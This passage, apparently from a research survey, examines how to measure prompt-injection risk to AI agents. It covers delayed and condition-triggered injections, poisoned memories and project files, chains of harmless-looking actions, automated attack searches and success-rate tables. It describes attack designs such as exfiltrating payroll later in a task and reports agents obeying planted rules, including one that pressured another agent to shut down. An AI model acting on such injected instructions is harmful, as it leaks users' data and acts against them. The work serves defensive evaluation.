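| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 5.3% | 38.8% |

The columns use different tasks, so comparisons between them are rough, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted task injection much better than some of the other attacks. Testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with task injection alone would have found no vulnerability.

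Some of the drifting attacks, however, went beyond stating false facts and claimed authority or redefined the task. A classifier trained to find malicious instructions cut the drifting attacks' success on GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 7.8%, but it would probably have helped much less against a false statement that a caterer had closed.

### Instructions that wait for a condition

Suppose a user gives an agent a long list of bookkeeping jobs. A document it reads during job 2 tells it to send the payroll to an outside address once the payroll is finished, which happens at job 40. Until then, an agent that will obey the instruction may behave exactly like one that has ignored it. A tester who scores only the first response, or stops the run after ten jobs, scores the injection zero.

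Optimizing for the first deviation can also lead a search away from such attacks. If a rewording drops the condition and makes the agent act immediately, its score rises even though there is no payroll to send yet. The search will then rank this version above one that would have succeeded at job 40.

If the condition arises by chance in 2% of sessions and the agent then obeys half the time, the harm occurs in only 1% of sessions, and a tester needs hundreds of sessions to be fairly sure of seeing it once. Five are enough if the tester creates the condition in every session. A tester who wrote the injection knows which condition to create, but a defender checking an unfamiliar document may not.

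Failure First's *The 50 Turn Sleeper* gives a second-hand account of *Deep-Cover Agents*, a study by Alex, Merzouk and Krueger. They planted injections into production systems, including the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini-CLI, and measured how long the agents behaved normally before acting on them. The agents reportedly behaved normally for more than 50 conversation turns. The account gives no success rate and doesn't say what triggered the harmful action, so it is evidence that such a delay is possible, but not that an attacker can produce one reliably.

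*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an injection triggered by the date. An agent called Ash followed a "constitution" in an outside document that someone other than its owner could edit. This person added special days with their own rules. On one, Ash was to speak to different users in different styles, such as pirate jargon, and on another it was to try to make other agents shut down. Ash complied and sent another agent a manipulative email to get it to shut down. It also removed users from a Discord server, sent unauthorized emails and shared the altered document with other agents. Obeying the rule about pirate jargon is a sign that the agent will accept the document's other rules, but a score based on harmful-looking actions would miss it because speaking in pirate jargon does no damage.

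### Memory and saved files

An instruction can also outlast the session in which the agent reads it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a supplier's brochure, and an instruction in the brochure leads the assistant to save a note that the user wants all invoices copied to an outside archive. Three weeks later, the user asks it to send an invoice. The assistant retrieves the note and also sends a copy to the attacker's archive, although the brochure is no longer in its context.

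Saving a user's preferences is normal work for an assistant with memory. If the tester doesn't count it as a deviation, the first session scores zero and the test ends before the harm. If the tester does count it, an injection gets full marks as soon as the assistant saves the note, even if it never retrieves the note again. The note is only the first of three requirements:

$$J(x) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

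Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the three separately. They embedded false memories about the user in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. One language model proposed reusable templates for getting a memory saved, while another explained why attempts had failed. They then had a model reword each memory to resemble requests the user might make later, which makes retrieval more likely. They did not optimize for whether the assistant would act on the memory. These are their results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, when the later request was on a related subject:

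| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The attack failed at different points in different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the memory, but acted on it more often than not once it was saved. GPT-5.4 saved nearly every memory, so optimizing further for saving could gain almost nothing, while the rate at which it used the memories could still rise. When the later request was on an unrelated subject, the retrieval rate fell to between 13% and 18%. A search that scores only the first session can't detect this drop.

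Multiplying the three rates can also overstate the harm. For GPT-5.4 the product is about 79%, but the end-to-end rates that Pulipaka and colleagues report for these goals range from 3% to 66% across models. One possible reason is that they tested later sessions with memories they had inserted themselves, to get enough data from models that rarely saved anything. An agent's own version of a memory may work less well.

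A search can adapt to defences at the memory-saving stage because the result of each attempt is available immediately. In the tests on conversational preferences, an optimized warning in the standing instructions cut the saving rate for Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%. When the search ran against the defended version, the rate rose to 64.6%.

In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) followed an attack to its final harm. Their simulated assistant reads an attacker's email and stores an instruction in memory that stays inactive until the user discusses a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant then emails what the user said to the attacker. The researchers used an automated search to refine the injected text on one version of the environment, then tested it on another. Depending on the type of memory, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85%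 with GPT-5 mini. The attack could still work after 100 harmless sessions.

Persistence also gives the attacker repeated chances. If a stored instruction has an independent 1% chance of causing harm in each session, it has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once in 100 sessions. A test that covers only one later session would make the instruction look nearly harmless.

The saved text can be in an ordinary project file instead of a dedicated memory system. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou et al., 2026) introduces ClawTrojan, a benchmark for agents that work with local files, notes and settings. It contains 339 attacks with a total of 919 malicious steps. In a typical attack, the agent copies a planted rule into a project file and later treats it as part of the project's normal procedure.

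| Model | Malicious steps that succeeded | Attacks in which every malicious step succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.1% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.0% | 74.3% |

GPT-5.4 resisted all 949 AgentDojo cases in the same study, but the contrast with its ClawTrojan result is partly due to how Tan and colleagues built ClawTrojan. They repaired attacks that failed on GPT-5.4 and then checked them on GLM-5.1. The result for DeepSeek V4 Flash is still high, and it is fairer because that model wasn't used in the repairs.

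The right-hand column doesn't measure uninterrupted attacks either, because each step starts from a prepared copy of the workspace that already contains any text planted in earlier steps. In a continuous run, the agent might have paraphrased the rule, put it in another file or left it out. An attack has 2.7 malicious steps on average. If each step succeeded independently 95.5% of the time, about 88% of attacks would succeed at every step. The measured 89.1% is close to this, so it adds little evidence about how well an attack survives from one step to the next.

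ClawTrojan also shows that a defence can miss attacks when it examines only the pending action. MELON, which checks whether outside content is driving the agent's next action, left the step success rate at 92.6%. Tan and colleagues' own defence, DASGuard, tracks where text in the workspace came from and removes instructions from untrusted sources before the agent can reuse them. It lowered the rate to 15.8%, but the rate was 92.7% without the source labels. DASGuard also wrongly intervened in 13% of harmless steps.

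The same idea suggests that untrusted text becoming a standing instruction is a better early signal for testers than a harmful-looking action. Testers would still have to measure how often the agent later retrieves and obeys that instruction.

### Memory attacks on deployed assistants

Piet and colleagues cite several attacks of this kind that security researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT and Gemini, in which planted text persisted in memory and led the assistant to leak private data. They describe most of these as proofs of concept that the vendors soon patched. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack on agents that update their own memory, in which the attacker controls only web content that the agent reads during a harmless session.

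After an attack is demonstrated, a vendor can block the route by which the data left and still let the assistant save what it reads. In 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their experiments and tried them by hand in the live web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The high rate for Claude reflects the choice of attacks, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected most attempts to plant agent actions in the main experiment. The researchers counted saved memories, so the results don't show how often a later session would have ended in harm. They don't report whether the vendors have since made changes.

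### Chains of harmless actions

In some attacks, the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a planted project plan leads an agent to move confidential contracts into a shared folder and, later, to give an outside contractor access to that folder. Either action could be routine on its own, but together they let the contractor read the contracts.

A first-deviation objective would probably score both actions as zero. If the tester decides in hindsight that moving the contracts was the deviation, the search will favour text that gets files moved, whether or not the contractor gets access. To detect the harm, the tester has to check who can open which files at the end of the run.

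Credit is also hard to divide when the harm requires two actions. Removing either action prevents the harm, so a removal test gives each full credit. Another method credits each action with the increase in the estimated chance of harm after it happens. If each action has an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of harm is 1% at the start, 10% after one action and 100% after both. Whichever action comes first gets 9 percentage points of credit, and the other gets 90. An early score therefore gives little credit to an action the attack needs.

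In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) generated 483 attacks, each made of two to six tool calls, in which the harmful purpose becomes apparent only with the last call. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 87.4% of the attacks succeeded after one live message from the attacker and 93.4% after up to three. The average over eight models was 91.2% after three messages.

These rates don't apply directly to injections, because the attacker in STAC speaks as the user. The agent has good reason to follow the user's requests, and the attacker can respond when the agent hesitates. Li and colleagues also ran the earlier calls themselves and presented them to the agent as conversation history, so the test measures only whether the agent will take the last step. In the contracts example, the test would start with the files already in the shared folder.

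Much of the success also didn't depend on the chain. On 390 of the cases, a single message asking for the final goal succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method, which used 2.8 turns on average. Some of that difference may come from having more chances to persuade the agent.

In Jiang and colleagues' version of the attack, the user is also malicious but prompts the agent for each call in turn. This succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73.3% of cases, compared with 27.2% for attempts to persuade the agent to do the whole malicious task. This is better evidence that splitting up a task can hide its purpose. An attack by injection is harder, because it must get the agent to take all the steps without a user asking for them. *ECLIPSE* (2026), a paper on attacks over long tasks, points out that the agent has to come across each planted piece in the right order and carry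 it through its later planning, so one error can end the attack.

### Planning the delay

A person who understands the task can often see why an attack should wait. In the bookkeeping example, someone who knows how an office prepares its payroll can write the condition directly. A person also came up with the special days in *Agents of Chaos*, and could decide in advance what the agent should do on each date.

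A search that starts without such a plan may have to find several parts of an attack before it earns any reward. Suppose a delayed attack needs the right condition, the right data and a way to send the data out. If a random rewording has an independent 5% chance of supplying each, only one in 8,000 will supply all three on average. A rewording that supplies two causes no harm, so it scores the same as one that supplies none. Rewarding early action instead would favour attacks that aren't delayed.

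Automated methods can produce delayed attacks when someone builds the delay into the problem. Piet and colleagues used a search to find effective text, but they had already decided that the instruction should enter memory and wait until a sensitive subject came up. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise divided their attack into stages before searching for the wording. Neither result shows that a search would have found the delay on its own.

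Language models can also do some of the planning. In AgentLAB, GPT-5.1 analyses the malicious task and writes a plan, and a second model turns the plan into text and revises it as the agent responds. Jiang and colleagues found that allowing more attack turns raised success more steeply than allowing more rounds of text optimization, on the two models and two attack types they examined most closely. Part of that rise is unavoidable, since an attack with no turns can't succeed, but the difference suggests that spreading a plan over several turns contributed more than optimizing the text. The attacker in these tests could revise the plan during the run, whereas someone who plants a single document has to plan the whole delay in advance.

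## What measured success rates say about real attack risk

Most success rates in the tests described so far apply to an agent that has already read an injection. The risk to a real user also depends on how often attackers try, how often the agent reads what they planted, and how much damage a successful attack does.

### The components of risk

Over a given period, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = n \times P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{exposure}) \times S$$

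where n is the number of attempts and S is the average loss when an attack succeeds. If the harm requires a deviation, the chance of harm after exposure is the deviation rate times the completion rate. Two agents can therefore have the same deviation rate and very different expected losses:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails sent to the user in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that the agent reads each one | 50% | 25% |
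| Deviation rate after reading | 20% | 20% |
| Completion rate | 50% | 25% |
| Average loss per harm | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected number of harms | 5 | 1.25 |
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $5,000 |

Agent A's expected loss is ten times agent B's, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 2.5. A tester who measured only deviation would rate the two agents equally risky.

The formula counts every harm in full. If the attacker wants one particular file, stealing it twice adds little, so the expected loss depends on the chance of at least one success. With independent attempts, that chance is about 99% for agent A and 72% for agent B, and the expected losses are about $9,900 and $2,900. Repeated attempts therefore remove much of the more resistant agent's advantage, shrinking the gap to a factor of about 3.5.

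A benchmark can measure at most the chance of harm after an agent is exposed to an injection. Real attack risk also depends on where the agent works, what it can access and who wants to attack it.

### When a search finds no attack

A developer whose automated search fails to hijack an agent may conclude that the agent is safe. This conclusion needs three premises: the search was strong enough to find an attack if one existed, its objective matched the harm, and its budget matched a real attacker's. Without them, the result is only a lower limit on how vulnerable the agent is, because

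$$J(\hat{x}) \le \max_x J(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the best injection that the search found. Running $\hat{x}$ more often makes the left side more precise but provides no information about injections the search never tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about alignment tests, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

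How much a failed search should reassure the developer depends on s, the chance that the search would have found a working attack if there was one. If the developer started with a probability v that the agent was vulnerable, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{search failed}) = \frac{v(1-s)}{v(1-s) + (1-v)}$$

With v at 90%, a weak search with s = 10% lowers the probability only to 89%.

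The best evidence on the strength of searches comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, who attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, and most of the new rates were above 90%. The team chose the attack that seemed most likely to work on each defence. For agents, they used an evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrites earlier injections and another scores and comments on the results. They allowed up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo cases and compared the search with a fixed template:

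| Defence | Agent's model | Template | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 mini | 0% | 75% |
| None | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |
| MELON | GPT-5 mini | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for injections | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 mini | 0% | 49% |

The search was counted as successful on a case if any of its queries worked, so some of the gap may come from its extra tries. Even so, a developer who had tested GPT-5 mini only with the template would have judged it safe without any defence.

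Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Since all 29 scenarios were vulnerable, 69% is a rough estimate of s, the probability that this search finds an attack when one exists. A developer who was 90% sure that an agent was vulnerable should still be about 74% sure after such a search fails. A failed search would bring that figure below 5% only if the search found existing attacks more than 99% of the time.

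The comparison is weaker evidence that people are better attackers than programs, because hundreds of people could try each scenario, whereas the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think that several independent searches would have done significantly better than one.

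Measured success rates also depend on the attack's search method. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient-based attack only on a jailbreak defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time, so their results don't show how gradient methods perform on agents. Hofer and colleagues compared search methods on agents and found that, on Qwen3-4B, the gradient-based GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. A failed GCG search is therefore weak evidence of safety.

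Some safety claims rest on an agent's design and don't depend on a search for attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because injected text can't add a tool call to a finished plan. But this design suits a limited range of tasks, and planted text might still change the content of an action already in the plan.

A strong search can also fail because its objective is wrong. If it selects for the first deviating action, it may discard the injections most likely to complete the attack, and it will miss those whose harm begins without a visible deviation. An attacker model may also learn to raise its score without producing a better attack. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in data. The attacker was supposed to make the model output a target phrase, but it learned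 to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. Language models have a known tendency to echo repeated text, so the high scores were not meaningful evidence about the defence.

Applying a measured success rate to real attacks also assumes that the attacker gets no more attempts than the tester, but a real attacker may get more. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Readers often can't make this comparison from published figures. VentureBeat compared the security figures published by three AI developers, and only one gave success rates by number of attempts, from 1 to 200.

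Claude Opus 4.5 was also the most resistant model in the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on it succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. At that rate, a tester making 100 attempts would have a 61% chance of seeing no success. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so participants showed little sign of running out of attacks.

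The programmer Simon Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because attackers need only one success and will look for the few attacks that still work. This is a good argument when attackers can easily retry and see the results, but it is weaker when an attacker sends one email and never learns what the agent did. Against many attackers of the second kind, the filter would prevent about 99% of the expected loss.

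### Many attacks, few techniques

An attack search can also succeed thousands of times and leave most of an agent's weaknesses unexplored. Developers often train the agent to resist the successful attacks, so it may remain vulnerable to attacks the search didn't find.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether a more successful search leads to a more robust agent. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith, the two reinforcement learning attacks described earlier, on 560 task pairs. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The team then trained separate copies of the model on the two collections and attacked each copy with three unfamiliar methods. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B. These are the success rates of the most effective of the three methods:

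| Model and type of training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models, but training on it produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons. This evidence is limited. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the test had only 40 task pairs, which the team chose because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Each pair accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so three of the four differences amount to one or two pairs. Only the first difference is large, at 19 pairs against 11.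 Every agent in the table had been trained, so the results don't show that training on more attacks is worse than no training.

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, kept reusing a few techniques, such as telling the agent that the user's task is finished. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques. A model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from another source. The grade should rise as long as an attacker keeps finding new techniques that those attacks also use. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's grade levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages.

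Both attackers already had incentives to vary their wording. RL-Hammer's attacker could earn its diversity reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He et al. instead rewarded successful injections that used techniques missing from the list, and the grade reached about 0.60. Attackers with around 250 tries per task then succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 pairs against agents trained with the full PIPETTE method. This method also changes how the agent learns from the attacks, so the wider range of techniques may explain only part of the improvement.

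Human attackers also repeat themselves. In the public competition, one participant contributed 63 successful attacks that followed nearly the same template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who trained an agent to resist all 63 might fix only one weakness. Counting distinct techniques would reveal this repetition, but according to *AutoPI* (2026), most earlier injection methods optimize for success and efficiency, not explicitly for diversity.

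### High deviation rates

A high deviation rate doesn't necessarily mean a high risk of harm. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that injections diverted six models from their tasks in 25% of cases on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. This doesn't mean a quarter of real tasks would end in harm, because the benchmark puts injections in the pages by design, and a diverted agent may not finish the attack, as happened in WASP. Small changes to the interface or context could also double the success rate, so the figures depend on the pages as well as the models.

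Severity can also reverse a comparison based on success rates. Suppose one agent can only read public pages and write summaries, and an injection spoils the summary 40% of the time, which costs $5. Another agent pays invoices, and an injection makes it send $5,000 to the attacker 1% of the time. The expected loss per exposure is $2 for the first agent and $50 for the second.

Tests also tend to give attackers more information than they would normally have. Participants in the public competition could read the conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to trigger. The organizers therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

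That description is more accurate about the participants' access than about their skill. The rates are averages over all attempts, including poor ones, but a real attacker can start with injections that have worked before. When the organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% of the original attempts. Some of the 2,679 had first succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which accounts for part of the increase.

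In most scenarios, the competition's rates also exclude harmful actions that the agent failed to conceal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Concealment affects severity because a user who learns of an attack may be able to limit the damage, but the user can't undo the disclosure if the agent has already sent a confidential file to a stranger.

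Developers' own figures can mislead when readers apply the rate for one type of attack to another. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by the user but on 3.77% of indirect ones. Using the first figure to estimate the risk from planted emails would understate it by a factor of about 75. TechRepublic adds that both figures are rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

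### Injections on the public web

Estimating exposure requires data on the injections people actually plant. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would come across one such page about every three and a half years.

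Site operators had put about 81% of these injections on their own sites. Common aims were to stop AI systems from using the content, to identify automated visitors and to improve someone's reputation. Most of the injections were not attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarize pages with injections. The models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

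But the average web page is a poor guide to targeted attacks. An attacker who wants a company's files will email the company or edit a document that its agent is likely to open, and a web crawl covers neither. Searching for known injection phrases also misses unusual wordings, such as a false statement that a caterer has closed.

Google found a similar mixture in its scan of the public web, including pranks, guidance for AI summaries, business promotion and attempts to keep agents away. A few injections aimed to steal data or delete files, but they were simple and mostly looked like experiments. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be a small number of pages. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks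 cheaper. In the risk formula, this would raise both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds.

*Fooling AI Agents* describes more serious attempts. It comes from Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against such attacks. In the company's data, Unit 42 found injections meant to trigger unauthorized payments, destroy data and get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer. It graded severity by the attacker's aim because it could see little of what had succeeded, and it knew of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer. None of these three studies counted completed harms to users, so the rate of harm in ordinary use remains unknown.

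### What a report should state

A reader can use a success rate to estimate risk only if the tester also reports how the test worked. For the mail assistant in the running example, the essential details might look like this:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Event counted | The confidential file reached the outside address, according to a check of sent mail. File searches are counted separately. |
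| Number of steps | The harm came four steps after exposure. Each run could continue for 30 steps. |
| Runs per injection | After the search ended, each of the 20 best injections had 100 new runs. |
| Attempts allowed | The search could try 500 injections per task. Success rates are given for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. |
| Access assumed | The attacker could see the agent's messages and tool calls, but not its reasoning or the user's request. |

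The number of runs per injection determines how precisely the tester knows that injection's success rate, while the number of attempts allowed is how many chances the attacker had to find or repeat a successful injection. If an injection causes no harm in 100 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level, and the report should give that limit instead of just 0%. The limit applies only to that injection in the tested conditions, so it doesn't cover other texts an attacker could write, or an attack that needs 50 steps when every run stopped at 30.
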